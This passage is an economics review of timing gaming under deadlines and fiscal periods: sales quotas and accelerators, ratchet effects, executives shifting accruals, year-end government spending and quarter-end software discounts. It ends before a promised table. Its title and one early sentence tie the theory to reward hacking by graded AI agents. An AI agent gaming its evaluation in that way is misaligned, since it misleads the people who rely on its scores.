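# Evidence that people game deadlines and fiscal periods, and what it implies for graded AI agents

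## How deadlines and reporting periods reward gaming

Timing gaming means changing when something happens, or when somebody records it, in order to score better without doing better work. For example, a salesperson might book an April order in March to reach a first-quarter target, or a training center might delay its report on an unemployed trainee in the hope that the trainee finds a job first. The practice can arise wherever someone judges results on a known date or over a known period. Economists, accountants and marketing researchers have looked for it since at least the 1980s in company accounts, sales records, schools and public programs.

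Most of this research starts from the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer or a government department, hires an agent to do something but cannot watch everything the agent does, so it ties the reward to something it can see. Holmström (2016) describes the basic model in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The agent chooses an effort e. The principal sees only a result x = e + ε, where ε stands for luck and measurement error, and pays an amount s(x) that depends only on that result. The agent may also be a lawyer serving a client or a doctor treating a patient. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a later version of the theory to AI agents.

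The basic model treats x as what the principal wants, but in practice the measure differs from the goal. For example, a firm wants profitable customers who come back next year but pays commission on signed orders.

People can gain from shifting results in time only if the reward scheme has both a measurement period and a threshold. The measurement period is the span, such as a quarter or a fiscal year, over which the principal adds up results and judges them before the count restarts from zero. A threshold is a level of the measure at which the reward jumps or its rate changes. Both are necessary because there is no other period to move a result into unless the count restarts, and a result earns the same in each period if there is no threshold. In sales, the usual threshold is a quota, a target that the firm sets for one salesperson or team for one period. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore,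 Rao and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey of Fortune 500 companies in which 95% used quotas.

### Two invented pay plans

Suppose a firm pays a salesperson a fixed bonus for every quarter in which she sells at least 100 units, and nothing for units beyond that. Her customers are flexible enough that she can pull a few orders forward from the next quarter or delay a few until then.

| Expected sales, first and second quarter | Bonuses if she moves nothing | What she moves | Recorded sales | Bonuses |
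|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 120 | 1 | pulls 5 forward | 100 and 115 | 2 |
| 70 and 95 | 0 | pushes 5 back | 65 and 100 | 1 |
| 110 and 95 | 1 | pushes 5 back | 105 and 100 | 2 |

In each row, the firm pays one more bonus but sells as many units as before. In his lecture, Holmström describes the same kind of salesperson, on a monthly bonus. If the month is nearly over and she is far from the target, she may move potential sales into the next month to get a head start. She may do the same if she has already met the target.

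Salespeople can also gain from timing their deals under a plan that pays no lump sum but has an accelerator, a point above which each further sale earns a higher commission rate. Suppose a salesperson earns 2% on the first $1m she sells in a quarter and 8% on anything above it, and she has two deals of $1m each. She earns $40,000 in total if they close in separate quarters, but $100,000 if they close in the same quarter, because the second deal then earns 8%.

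Now suppose that one customer would sign next quarter at full price, but the salesperson offers 10% off for a signature this week. Recorded sales are $1.9m, and her commission is $20,000 plus 8% of $900,000, or $92,000. That is $52,000 more than the $40,000 she would have earned by waiting. The firm gives up $100,000 of revenue and also pays her the extra $52,000. Each dollar of discount costs her only eight cents, so she could take 75% off the deal and still earn $40,000. How far she can go depends on how much authority over prices the firm has given her. The salespeople whom Kishore and colleagues studied at a pharmaceutical company could set prices within a band and negotiate credit periods and billing cycles.

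Both plans are instances of one sum. Let w(x) be the pay for a period with recorded result x. Moving k units from the second period into the first changes total pay by

G = [w(x₁ + k) − w(x₁)] − [w(x₂) − w(x₂ − k)]

which is what the units earn in the period they enter, less what they would have earned in the period they leave. (For a push-back, swap the periods.) With expected sales of 95 and 120, five units are worth a whole bonus in the first quarter and nothing in the second.

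### What the sum predicts

The theory is testable because the value of G depends on where the agent stands relative to the threshold. A salesperson slightly short of quota in the last days of a quarter should pull forward only as many orders as she needs to reach it, since further sales earn nothing extra under a bonus. Records should therefore show bunching, an excess of cases just on the rewarded side of the threshold. A salesperson with no hope of reaching the quota should delay her remaining orders, because they are worth nothing to her this quarter and may help in the next one.

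Once she has passed the quota, her incentive depends on the pay plan. Under a bonus, further units again earn her nothing now, so she delays them. Under a commission that begins or steps up at the quota, each further unit earns the higher rate now but might fall below the quota next quarter, so she has reason to keep pulling sales forward. Kishore and colleagues derive these cases from a model with two quarters of two months each. The salesperson sees the first month's sales and then scales the second month's up or down from their natural level, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Because of that cost, salespeople in the model shift only some of their orders.

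Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, calls the two moves forward selling and delayed selling. He warns that anyone looking for them in a firm's total sales may miss them, because on the same day in March some salespeople will probably be pulling orders in while others push them out, and the effects can cancel out.

Effort should also depend on how close someone is to the threshold. In *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, Georgiadis (2022) imagines a salesperson who checks the quarter's sales every morning and decides how hard to work. If he has hit the quota, he has no reason to continue, and if he thinks it is out of reach, he gives up.

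A quota bonus also gives salespeople a reason to start slowly. Suppose that ordinary work will bring in 80, 95 or 105 units by the end of the quarter, each equally likely, and that a burst of extra effort adds 10. With a quota of 100, the burst changes the bonus only in the middle case. A salesperson who waits until she can nearly tell how the quarter will end makes the extra effort only in that case, and earns the same bonuses as if she had made it in the first month every time. However, the prediction of low early effort is weaker than the predictions about moving orders. Cramming work into a few weeks is more tiring than spreading it out, and a sale that takes two months to win cannot wait for the third. Slow sales in April may also be the result of pulling April's orders into March, which leaves few orders for April however hard the salesperson works.

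### Why a constant rate removes the gain

Suppose pay is a salary plus a constant rate per unit, w(x) = s + bx. Then each bracket in the sum equals bk, and G is zero. The k units add the same amount to pay whichever period they are counted in, so nobody profits from moving them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, came to linear pay by another route, starting from a puzzling result. James Mirrlees had shown in the 1970s that a crude step contract does remarkably well in the basic model. The principal pays a fixed wage if the result clears a low bar and imposes a harsh penalty if it does not. If luck follows a normal distribution, a terrible result is very strong evidence of slacking, so the threat gets nearly full effort from the agent while exposing an honest one to very little risk. This requires an agent who chooses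 effort once, without seeing how things are going.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent repeatedly chooses how hard to work after seeing the results so far. Under their assumptions, the best contract pays the same amount for every sale, regardless of when it happens, and the agent responds with steady effort. They attribute this result partly to the agent's many options, which would let the agent exploit a complicated non-linear pay formula.

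The assumptions are strong. The agent's dislike of risk must not vary with wealth, the cost of effort must be like a money cost, and one day's action must not affect any other day's result. That last condition rules out carrying an order from March to April. Strictly, then, the theorem covers an agent who varies effort, while the simple sum above covers an agent who moves results. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, values the paper that proves the theorem more for an implicit warning than for its defense of linear pay. The warning is that a non-linear contract makes an agent's incentives change from day to day with the running total, so that gaming follows naturally.

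Linear pay makes G zero only if the rate stays the same across periods and the agent does not mind waiting for the money. A salesperson who plans to resign in April, for example, wants every order in March. A constant rate also does not fix a bad measure. In one of Holmström's examples, the measure is x = e₁ + e₂ but the principal values only e₁, so under linear pay, effort on e₂, which he calls manipulation, earns the same rate as real work. A firm that uses thresholds to concentrate rewards on the outcomes most indicative of hard work can sometimes get the same effort for less pay, so it may be sensible for that firm to tolerate some gaming.

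### Targets that rise after success

So far the example has assumed that the quota stays at 100 whatever the salesperson does. Kishore and colleagues also hold the quota constant in their model, and concede that the simplification is not harmless. Many principals base the next target on the last result. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described this practice as almost universal in economic planning and analyzed the problem it creates for an enterprise, which has to weigh the reward for doing better now against the tougher targets that will follow.

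A variant of the bonus plan shows the ratchet effect. Suppose the next quota rises by half of any excess over the current quota of 100, and a salesperson can sell 130 units this quarter and 110 the next. If she records every sale as it comes, the quota rises to 115, she misses it, and she earns only one bonus. If she forgoes ten sales, she records 120, the quota rises to 110, and she just meets it, earning both bonuses. She can also earn both by pushing four sales back to the next quarter, which loses the firm no sales. She then records 126, the quota rises to 113, and she reaches 114. The ratchet effect thus discourages overshooting and gives a salesperson who is having an excellent quarter another motive to push sales back.

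Gibbons reports that division managers at the H.J. Heinz Company received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by manipulating the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the firm. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) suspect that moving benchmarks in American job-training programs encourage similar gaming, because a poor early result leaves room for improvement later.

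The strength of the ratchet effect seems to depend on the setting. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found a substantial effect in an experiment and nearly eliminated it by introducing labor market competition. Presumably a worker who can leave has less to fear from an employer who raises targets. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) caution that the tests used in earlier studies can show a ratchet effect where none exists.

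### Three classes of distorted response

Re-dating an order form and giving away $100,000 both raise a quarter's sales, but they do very different amounts of damage. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, economists who spent years studying the job-training records, classify such responses in their chapter of the volume by Heckman and colleagues. In their model, an agent's effort e on an activity raises the measure by m·e and the real goal by v·e. An agent who cares only about the measure maximizes m·e − ½c·e², where ½c·e² is the burden of the effort, and so chooses e = m/c. The principal would prefer e = v/c. The response is distorted whenever these two levels of effort differ, and the signs of m, v and c determine its class.

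| Class | Effect on the measure | Effect on the goal | Cost | Example from sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting manipulation | m > 0 | v = 0 | c = 0 | writing a March date on an April order |
| Costly gaming | m > 0 | v ≤ 0 | c ≥ 0, with v < 0 or c > 0 or both | a deep discount to bring a deal forward |
| Marginal misallocation | m ≠ v | v > 0 | c > 0 | useful work on whatever the measure counts, at the expense of more useful work |

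Courty and Marschke call the class in the middle row "gaming". We use "costly gaming" here to distinguish it from the wider everyday sense of the word. When c = 0, the formula m/c has no finite value, which in practice means that the agent manipulates the books as far as the supply of movable orders and the rules allow. The model also has only one period, but an order pulled forward raises one quarter's measure and lowers the next quarter's by the same amount. For timing gaming, m therefore has to stand for the effect in the period where the reward is at stake.

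The remedy depends on the class of gaming. If a firm knows that everyone adds about five re-dated units, it can set the quota at 105 and do nothing more. If only some people do it, or the firm doesn't know about it, the firm overpays the manipulators and misreads its own figures. Costly gaming is worth eliminating because it wastes resources as well as corrupting the information. For marginal misallocation, Courty and Marschke recommend finer measures, or a supervisor's judgment alongside the measure.

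The pharmaceutical salespeople show how a pay plan can reduce one of these problems while encouraging another. Visits to pharmacies produced orders at once. Visits to doctors built loyalty, which in the model of Kishore and colleagues is worth more to the firm but shows up less in measured sales. A commission plan therefore tilts salespeople toward pharmacies. Under a bonus plan, a salesperson who has passed the quota has nothing to gain from another pharmacy order that quarter, and the model predicts a turn toward doctors. Flat pay above the quota therefore reduces the misallocation, but it also encourages push-back.

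### Why timing is good ground for detection

Distorted responses are hard to prove. A researcher rarely observes m, v or c and, as Courty and Marschke (2008) point out in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, usually can't observe the behavior itself either. Suppose a training center is scored on how many trainees find jobs, and it prefers applicants who look employable. That preference may be a distortion, or it may be good policy if employable people gain the most from training. To find out, a researcher would need to know what each applicant would have earned without the training, which nobody observes.

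Studying timing removes much of this difficulty. The last day of a fiscal year matters to customers' needs or trainees' skills only through the rules of accounting and reward. The principal gains nothing from the date itself, so v is close to zero by construction. A researcher can read the deadline and the threshold off the contract, predict who should move activity earlier or later, and check whether they do. If orders jump on the final day among exactly those salespeople who were slightly short of quota, there are few innocent explanations.

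Sales can peak at the end of a quarter for innocent reasons. Steenburgh raises the possibility that customers themselves put off spending until the last month, which would produce a peak regardless of how sellers are paid. A convincing study therefore needs a comparison, such as sellers in the same market with no quarterly quota, or firms whose fiscal years end in different months. Studying timing also requires detailed knowledge of contracts, and it mainly catches accounting manipulation, which Courty and Marschke expect to do less direct harm than the other two classes. Timing is therefore good evidence that people respond to the rules of measurement, but a poor guide to the total damage that measurement does.

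### Four behaviors that look alike in the data

Several things can raise a score around a deadline, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the rest.

Moving results means shifting a sale, a cost or a completed case from one period to another, as in the bonus plan above. It produces a gain in one period and a matching loss in the neighboring one. If sales rise in March with no shortfall in April or later, the rise has another cause.

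When a measured quantity fluctuates on its own, the party being judged can raise its score by choosing when to measure, without making anything else worse. For example, a training center with several weeks in which to report can wait while a trainee is out of work and file on the day the trainee starts a job. The trainee's career may be exactly what it would have been otherwise. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the score on the chosen date with the score on a date the center could not choose.

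Manipulating test conditions means changing who takes a test, their state when they take it, or the setting, so that the score rises without a lasting gain. A school can do this even when the exam date is fixed, for example by arranging for its weakest pupils to be absent. The natural way to check for it is to give a second test under ordinary conditions with everyone present.

Concentrating effort before the deadline is the hard case to classify, because it may not be gaming. A salesperson who makes twice as many calls in the last two weeks of March may bring in customers the firm would never otherwise have had. If total sales over both quarters go up, the firm benefited from paying the bonus. The extra effort can still be wasteful if the same hours would have done more good in January or if tired people make worse decisions, and in those cases it counts as marginal misallocation.

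Sales totals alone are often not enough to tell whether salespeople worked harder late in the period or only changed the dates they reported. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal years and less at the beginning. Courty and Marschke classify this pattern as accounting manipulation if salespeople shifted only what they reported, and as marginal misallocation if they shifted their effort.

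## Sales, earnings and spending at the end of the fiscal year

Most businesses have a busy season, and for many it falls near the end of the fiscal year. A rise in sales in the last fiscal quarter is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless fiscal-year effects are separated from seasonal ones. Oyer separated them for manufacturers by using the fact that companies in the same industry end their fiscal years in different months.

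Two hypothetical toolmakers sell to the same kind of customer. Each sells 100 units in an ordinary quarter, an extra 10 in spring, and an extra 5 in the last quarter of its own fiscal year.

| Fiscal year ends in | Sales, April to June | Sales, October to December |
|---|---|---|
| December | 110 | 105 |
| June | 115 | 100 |

We can't tell from the second firm's figures alone whether its 15 extra units came from spring or from its approaching year-end. Comparing the two firms in the same months removes the effect of the season, because spring affects both. The June firm sells 5 more units than its competitor in spring and 5 fewer in autumn, a difference that follows the fiscal year. With many firms, the same comparison separates sales into each firm's usual level, a seasonal effect shared by its industry, and an effect of the fiscal quarter.

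This only works if firms' fiscal year-ends differ enough. According to *The Choice of Fiscal Year and the Earnings–Return Relationship* (2019), most firms use the calendar year, but American year-ends vary a good deal across and within industries.

The year-end peak and early dip that Oyer found are in addition to normal seasonal variation. *The Fourth-Quarter Earnings Effect* (Binz and Kapons, 2025) gives a more recent idea of their size. It estimates that fourth-quarter sales exceeded first-quarter sales by 1.1% of total assets at American public companies outside finance and utilities from 1989 to 2023. Average quarterly sales were 24.5% of assets, so the gap is between 4% and 5% of a quarter's sales. That is not a large swing for a typical company, but it is an average over salespeople and managers with very different incentives.

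The comparison's weak point is that firms choose when their fiscal year ends. *Clustered Disclosures by Competing Firms* (Fried and Sinha, 2008) models that choice and finds that the seasonality of the business is a leading factor. Retailers, for example, tend to close their books just after Christmas. If the June toolmaker chose June because its customers, unlike its competitor's, like to buy then, the table would look the same without any gaming.

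### Prices, products and the people who sell

Oyer (1995), in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, found that firms in many industries charged substantially lower average prices toward the end of the fiscal year. This suggests that salespeople were discounting to get orders before the deadline, since a seller has no obvious reason to cut prices when customers already want to buy more. The evidence is not conclusive, because shops also hold sales in busy seasons. Lower prices also mean that revenue understates the extra volume. If prices fall by 4% and revenue still rises by 3%, the firm has sold about 7% more goods.

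However, price cuts did not account for the whole seasonal pattern in revenue. Oyer also found that the pattern varied across industries with the type of product, the method of distribution and the average turnover of salespeople. A theory based on quotas would predict such differences. A factory can take delivery of a machine in December instead of January, but a café can't stock up on milk a month early. A salesperson who expects to leave soon has little reason to worry about a shortage of orders in the new year. Oyer's interpretation is that all salespeople can vary their effort over the year but only some can influence when customers buy. This is sensible, but it rests on correlations across industries that differ in many other ways.

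A dip in a firm's total sales after a deadline does not prove that salespeople moved orders. Suppose a company normally sells 100 units a quarter. It will record 105 and then 95 if its salespeople pull five units of January orders into December, but also if they work harder in December and then work less in January because the next deadline is far away. The dip rules out only the most favorable explanation, in which people work harder in December and return to their normal pace afterward.

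The totals also don't show who was responsible. Executives with annual bonuses can approve discounts, ship early or loosen credit terms for every customer, and salespeople with quotas can do some of the same things one customer at a time. Oyer did not see the companies' pay contracts and had to assume that incentives ran to the end of the fiscal year. Many quotas run for a quarter, which may cause a rush in the last weeks of all four quarters, and a comparison between quarters would miss most of it. To separate these possibilities, researchers need the sales records of individuals whose pay plans are known.

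### Executives between a floor and a ceiling

Executives can also change a company's reported profit without changing its sales. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, collected the bonus contracts of 94 of the largest American industrial companies and tested whether the companies made the accounting choices that would earn executives the largest bonuses.

The contracts mostly followed one pattern. In 1980, for example, Standard Oil of California set aside for bonuses 2% of the amount by which its annual income exceeded 6% of its capital. Thirty of the 94 companies had plans that also specified a ceiling. With E for earnings, L for the floor, U′ for the largest excess over the floor that counts, and p for the percentage, the bonus is

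B = p × min{U′, max{E − L, 0}}

The bonus is zero up to the floor, rises at a constant rate above it, and stops rising at the ceiling, L + U′.

Executives influence E through accruals, the adjustments that turn the cash a business generates into reported earnings. Accounting rules dictate some accruals, but executives can choose others, for example by deciding how fast to depreciate a machine or whether to delay a delivery of inventory at the end of the year. In Healy's model, the chosen accruals can add or subtract at most K in any year, and they must sum to zero over the manager's time with the company, so a manager who adds profit this year has to subtract it later. With an invented floor of 100, a ceiling of 150 and K = 10, the manager's best choices look like this.

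| Earnings before chosen accruals | Chosen accruals | Reported earnings | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −10 | 70 | no bonus is possible, so save profit for next year |
| 125 | +10 | 135 | each unit earns a bonus now |
| 145 | +5 | 150 | profit above the ceiling earns nothing |
| 155 | −5 | 150 | the excess may earn a bonus next year |
| 170 | −10 | 160 | same reason, up to the limit |

The choice in the first row is called "taking a bath". When earnings are very close to the floor, the manager's choice depends on next year's prospects and on how willing the manager is to take risks. With earnings of 97, for instance, adding 10 earns a bonus on 7 this year but removes 10 from next year's earnings.

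Healy sorted 1,527 company-years into those below the floor, those in the paying range and those above the ceiling, and compared their accruals. In plans with both a floor and a ceiling, negative accruals, which reduce earnings, were more common below the floor and above the ceiling than in the paying range. The result was less clear for plans with only a floor. Negative accruals were about as frequent below the floor (62% of company-years) as above it (64%), but their average size fitted the theory, at −3.7% of assets below the floor and −1.6% above it. Inventory accruals followed the pattern fairly strongly across all plans, and were positive in 80% of company-years in the paying range, 69% above the ceiling and 59% below the floor.

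A second test is more convincing. Healy compared companies with similar cash flows, some with a ceiling in their bonus plan and some without. Companies with a ceiling had lower accruals than the others in nine of ten comparisons when their earnings had passed it, and higher accruals in nine of ten when their earnings had not. One would expect that reversal if executives were putting profit aside in very good years and bringing it back in others.

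Healy acknowledged a flaw in the evidence at the floor. He assigned company-years to the group below the floor by their reported earnings, which already include accruals. A company that writes off a failed factory will report lower earnings as a result, which can put it in the group below the floor with a large negative accrual, whatever its executives are paid. The ceiling has a similar problem, because an unexpected surge in demand brings in cash and empties the warehouse, which lowers inventory accruals without any action by the manager. Healy compared plans with and without a ceiling partly to address this. He also found that formal changes of accounting method, such as a switch in how a company depreciates its equipment, did not follow the bonus incentives. He suggested that managers see more drawbacks in shifting income through such changes than through accruals.

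Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings*, confirmed only half of Healy's result. They found that managers reduced earnings when their bonuses were at the maximum, but found no evidence that managers did so when earnings were too low for any bonus. FORRT's public atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *The effect of bonus schemes on accounting decisions*. Healy had warned of selection bias in the low-earnings result, so the bias may well have produced that finding. The result for managers at the maximum bonus looks firmer, but it also relies on accruals, which reflect ordinary business as well as managers' choices.

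### Why earnings fall when sales rise

Profits fall in the last fiscal quarter even though sales rise, whereas both should rise if executives mainly used the quarter to lift the year's results. Binz and Kapons found that average earnings went from −10.5% of total assets in the first three quarters to −15.4% in the fourth, a drop of 47.4%. These averages are negative because some companies make very heavy losses, while the median company is close to breaking even. The drop is 13.9% of assets among the smallest 25% of companies and only 0.5% among the largest 25%.

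The fourth-quarter fall in earnings, like the rise in sales, seems to depend on fiscal timing. It remains when Binz and Kapons compare companies in the same industry and month that are in different quarters of their fiscal years. Sales and cash from operations are both higher in the fourth quarter, so the fall comes from expenses, especially managers' estimates of costs. Binz and Kapons separately checked the estimated costs of unpaid customer debts, warranty claims and inventory that has lost value, and all three rose in the fourth quarter.

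One explanation is that managers use their discretion to keep these estimates low in the first three quarters, when auditors give the accounts only a light review, and enter realistic numbers for the full audit. The other is that managers don't know the costs until somebody adds them up at the end of the year. Suppose warranty claims will cost a company 40 this year, and it books 8 in each of the first three quarters. The audit establishes the total of 40. Companies do not prepare a separate report for the fourth quarter, so its expense is the total minus the first three quarters, or 16, whether managers set the earlier estimates too low deliberately or by mistake.

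The fourth-quarter dip can do little to raise an executive's annual bonus because it doesn't change the year's total earnings, as Kapons points out in INSEAD Knowledge's *What's Behind the Fourth-Quarter Earnings Dip?* The executives in Healy's study, by contrast, gain by moving profit from one year to another. Moving an expense from May to December could still raise the share price for a few months, but that would be a different motive from increasing a bonus.

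Binz and Kapons favor the explanation that companies correct earlier estimates in their year-end accounts. Their best evidence is that the fourth-quarter fall is clear among companies with the smallest share of controllers, the staff who track costs and budgets, but too small to distinguish from zero among those with the largest share. The fall is also about five times as large at companies with serious weaknesses in their internal controls as at others (7.9% of assets against 1.5%). It appears at all levels of earnings, though it is larger at lower levels, so companies taking extra losses after missing their targets cannot fully explain it.

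Their evidence against deliberate manipulation is less decisive. Binz and Kapons point out that the fall is smaller in company-quarters with high discretionary accruals, a standard measure of earnings management. But a large charge at the end of the year lowers accruals in that quarter, so the biggest falls will tend to be in quarters with low accruals. Healy's test at the floor has a similar problem. A better test comes from March 2000, when American regulators began to require auditors to review the interim reports. If managers had been exploiting the lack of scrutiny, the fall should have shrunk, but it grew. However, the period that Binz and Kapons examined (1998 to 2001) also includes the collapse of technology shares.

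Weak controls are also a little ambiguous, because they make honest mistakes more likely and also make it easier to shade an estimate. Binz and Kapons note that the effect is concentrated in small companies, which face less public scrutiny, and that this raises a concern about good faith. On balance, late correction explains the pattern better than manipulation does, but both can occur in the same company and even in the same estimate.

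### Spending a budget before it expires

Government spending has the sharpest year-end spike. The US federal fiscal year ends on September 30, and most agencies must commit their discretionary money by then or return it to the Treasury. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

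A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney about a call that came every September 30 at 9 p.m. Pacific time, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East. The caller wanted to know whether the officer could spend some money in the remaining three hours. Consistent with this account, spending on contracts under $100,000, which need less oversight, was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the fiscal year. Larger contracts showed no such increase, nor did small ones earlier in the week.

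The year-end surge in spending was strongest where agencies had a choice about timing, in construction, office furniture and information technology. It was slight for fuel, because the law forbids agencies from paying for next year's needs with this year's money, and for weapons systems, which are planned far in advance and have more flexible funding.

Heavy spending in September might be harmless if agencies had good projects waiting, so Liebman and Mahoney examined the quality of 686 major IT projects, worth $130 billion, using the government's public ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings combined cost, punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer, and a low assessment overrode the other two. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which other characteristics the comparison controlled for.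 In a simpler model, they scored one point lower than other projects.

A few very large failures account for some of this. Measured by dollars, 48.7% of last-week spending went to projects with a rating below 4, against 8.6% in the rest of the year. Counting each project once, the shares were 10.6% and 5.7%. The cost and punctuality scores showed no significant difference, so the result depends on the officers' judgment. The gap was about the same among officers who joined the agency too recently to remember the September rush, so it probably doesn't come from officers marking down projects they remembered from it. To test whether poor contracting offices simply leave things late, Liebman and Mahoney compared projects within the same office. They found a drop of similar size, although they could identify the office for only about 40% of projects.

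The Department of Justice can serve as a comparison because its spending deadline is softer. Since 1992 it has had special authority to roll over some of its unused money into a fund for IT and related projects.

| Share of spending in the last week | Other spending | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Other agencies | 8.5% | 12.1% |

At other agencies, the share of IT spending that falls in the last week of the fiscal year is 3.6 percentage points higher than the share of other spending. At Justice it is 5.9 points lower. The 9.5-point difference is the estimated effect of rollover. It is hard to explain by a general habit of the department, since its other spending surged as it did at other agencies. The evidence on quality is encouraging but much thinner, because only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week. That project had the highest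 rating of the 15.

An agency with an expiring budget has a deadline but no performance target. It isn't rewarded for reaching a particular level of spending, but it loses any money left at the end of September. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency divides a fixed budget between two halves of the year without knowing how useful money will be in the second half. It sensibly holds some back in the first half in case of, say, an influenza outbreak. If no such need arises, it spends the remainder anyway, even on things worth less to the public than they cost. Average spending is therefore higher in the second half and average quality lower, although the agency has misreported nothing and has no score to improve. An agency may also fear that Congress will cut its next budget if it leaves money unspent, which would add something like the ratchet effect, but the model produces the surge without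 that fear.

### What seasonal totals can establish

Corporate buyers may also be using up expiring budgets, which could explain some of the sales at the end of the year. That would be a serious problem for a simple count of December sales. It is a smaller problem for Oyer's comparison, because a December rush by buyers should reach every seller in the industry, including those whose fiscal year ends in June.

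Aggregate records can show fairly convincingly that people act on an administrative calendar, since a leaking roof doesn't become more urgent because the fiscal year is about to end. The records are much weaker evidence of why people act this way. A last-week surge in spending might consist of useful projects that an agency had planned as a reserve, and a fourth-quarter fall in earnings might be an honest correction.

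A flat average doesn't prove good behavior either, because downward manipulation of earnings by some executives can offset upward manipulation by others, and delayed orders can offset orders pulled forward.

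## Sales records of individual salespeople and lenders

A researcher who has individual salespeople's sales records and pay plans can calculate who stood to gain from moving an order on a particular day, and compare them with colleagues who did not.

If a salesperson is slightly short of her quota near the end of a quarter but still reaches it, what happens afterward depends on how she reached it.

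| How she reaches the quota | Her sales next quarter | Price | Quality of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| persuades a customer to sign early | lower | same | same |
| offers a discount for an early signature | lower | lower | same |
| makes more sales calls | same | same | same |
| accepts customers she would normally turn away | same | same | worse |

None of these signs is decisive by itself. Sales also dip in April if a salesperson works hard in March and then rests, and a discount may win a customer who would otherwise never have bought. Most researchers have had to rely mainly on one sign, because few companies' records contain all of them.

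### Discounts on software deals

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied prices at a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large systems that companies buy to run their operations. According to Kwak's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), the data cover close to 8,000 deals that 412 salespeople closed over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%.

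Commissions in this industry rise steeply with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter. *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, a companion paper by Larkin, gives a representative schedule. A $250,000 deal earns the salesperson 2%, or $5,000, if it is her only deal that quarter, and 24%, or $60,000, if her other deals exceed $6 million. Salespeople could cut the price by 20% without asking anyone. If a 20% discount moves the deal into the quarter with the higher rate, the salesperson earns $48,000 instead of $5,000, while the vendor receives $50,000 less from the customer and pays $43,000 more in commission.

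Salespeople couldn't choose the date of every deal, because most sales took 12 to 24 months to complete and some customers could buy only when their budgets allowed. They therefore tended to time smaller, flexible deals to coincide with large ones whose dates they couldn't change.

For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. A salesperson has a strong reason to close a deal in the second quarter if it would pay her $5,000 in the first, $60,000 in the second and $10,000 in the third, but no reason to prefer any quarter if it would pay $10,000 in all three. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters that paid them best, and estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. That is about as much as the vendor paid in commissions, according to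 *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007), a summary of an earlier version of the work.

The same summary reports that 75% of sales fell on the last day of the quarter and 5% on the first. This timing is weaker evidence about commissions than the prices are, because customers who expect a discount at the end of the quarter will wait for it. Kwak notes that discounts were highest at both the beginning and the end of the quarter. The early discounts would make sense if salespeople sometimes pay customers to delay an order until the next quarter.

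A vendor might also discount on purpose, using price discrimination to charge less to customers who would otherwise not buy and more to those who would buy anyway. A quarter-end sale could do this by attracting customers who care enough about price to wait, and the lower prices would then benefit the vendor. Larkin ran robustness checks and concluded that price discrimination does not explain the result. The design of the comparison also counts against this explanation, because a sale planned by the vendor should lower prices for every salesperson at the same time, while the gain in commission depends on what else each salesperson is closing.

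Some of the correlation may arise because salespeople who discount freely, for whatever reason, close more deals and so reach higher commission rates. This is less of a concern when the high rate comes from one very large order whose date the customer has fixed.

A reader with 25 years in the industry objected in a comment on Kwak's post that executives chasing quarterly numbers cause most quarter-end discounts, and that a salesperson could rarely give 30% off without approval. General pressure from executives does not easily explain why salespeople who stood to earn more commission sold at lower prices. But someone approved the larger discounts, so managers with their own targets may have caused some of the 6% to 8%.

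The figure also leaves out the pay plan's possible benefits, so it is not the plan's net cost. Kwak points out that accelerators may make salespeople work harder, and that the extra sales may be worth more than the lost revenue. Larkin raises the possibility that such plans attract salespeople who overestimate their chance of reaching the highest rates and work harder than they rationally should. Managers said they needed the plan to keep their star salespeople. Calculating the net cost would require knowing what the same people would have sold at a constant rate.

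The salespeople in the companion paper also timed deals for a reward that was barely financial. Every year the vendor admitted the top 10% of salespeople by annual sales to a "Sales Club", which brought a company-wide email from the chief executive, a gold star on the business card and a short trip worth at most $2,000. At the end of the third quarter, the vendor told everyone the current cutoff. A salesperson close to it who expected a very large order in January could hold her smaller deals until then for a higher commission, or close them in December to get into the club. From these choices, Larkin estimated that the average salesperson in this position would give up about $27,000 to get in. Members had no better careers afterward than people who had narrowly missed the cutoff. A researcher who knew only the commission schedule would have predicted that these salespeople would hold their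 smaller deals until January.

### Looking for a dip after the deadline

Steenburgh came to a much more favorable conclusion about a Fortune 500 maker of office equipment, using monthly sales records for 2,570 salespeople from 1999 to 2001. About half of their pay was salary. The rest came from commission, three quarterly bonuses, a larger annual bonus, and a higher commission rate on sales beyond the annual quota.

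Steenburgh counted any shortfall in January as sales moved into December, and the rest of the December rise as extra effort. To remove the effect of customers' buying habits, he used the sales of about 800 smaller firms that resold the company's products and had no quarterly or annual bonuses. He also sorted the salespeople by how much of their annual quota they had met by the end of November. The table gives his estimates in thousands of dollars, compared with a baseline of about 71 a month.

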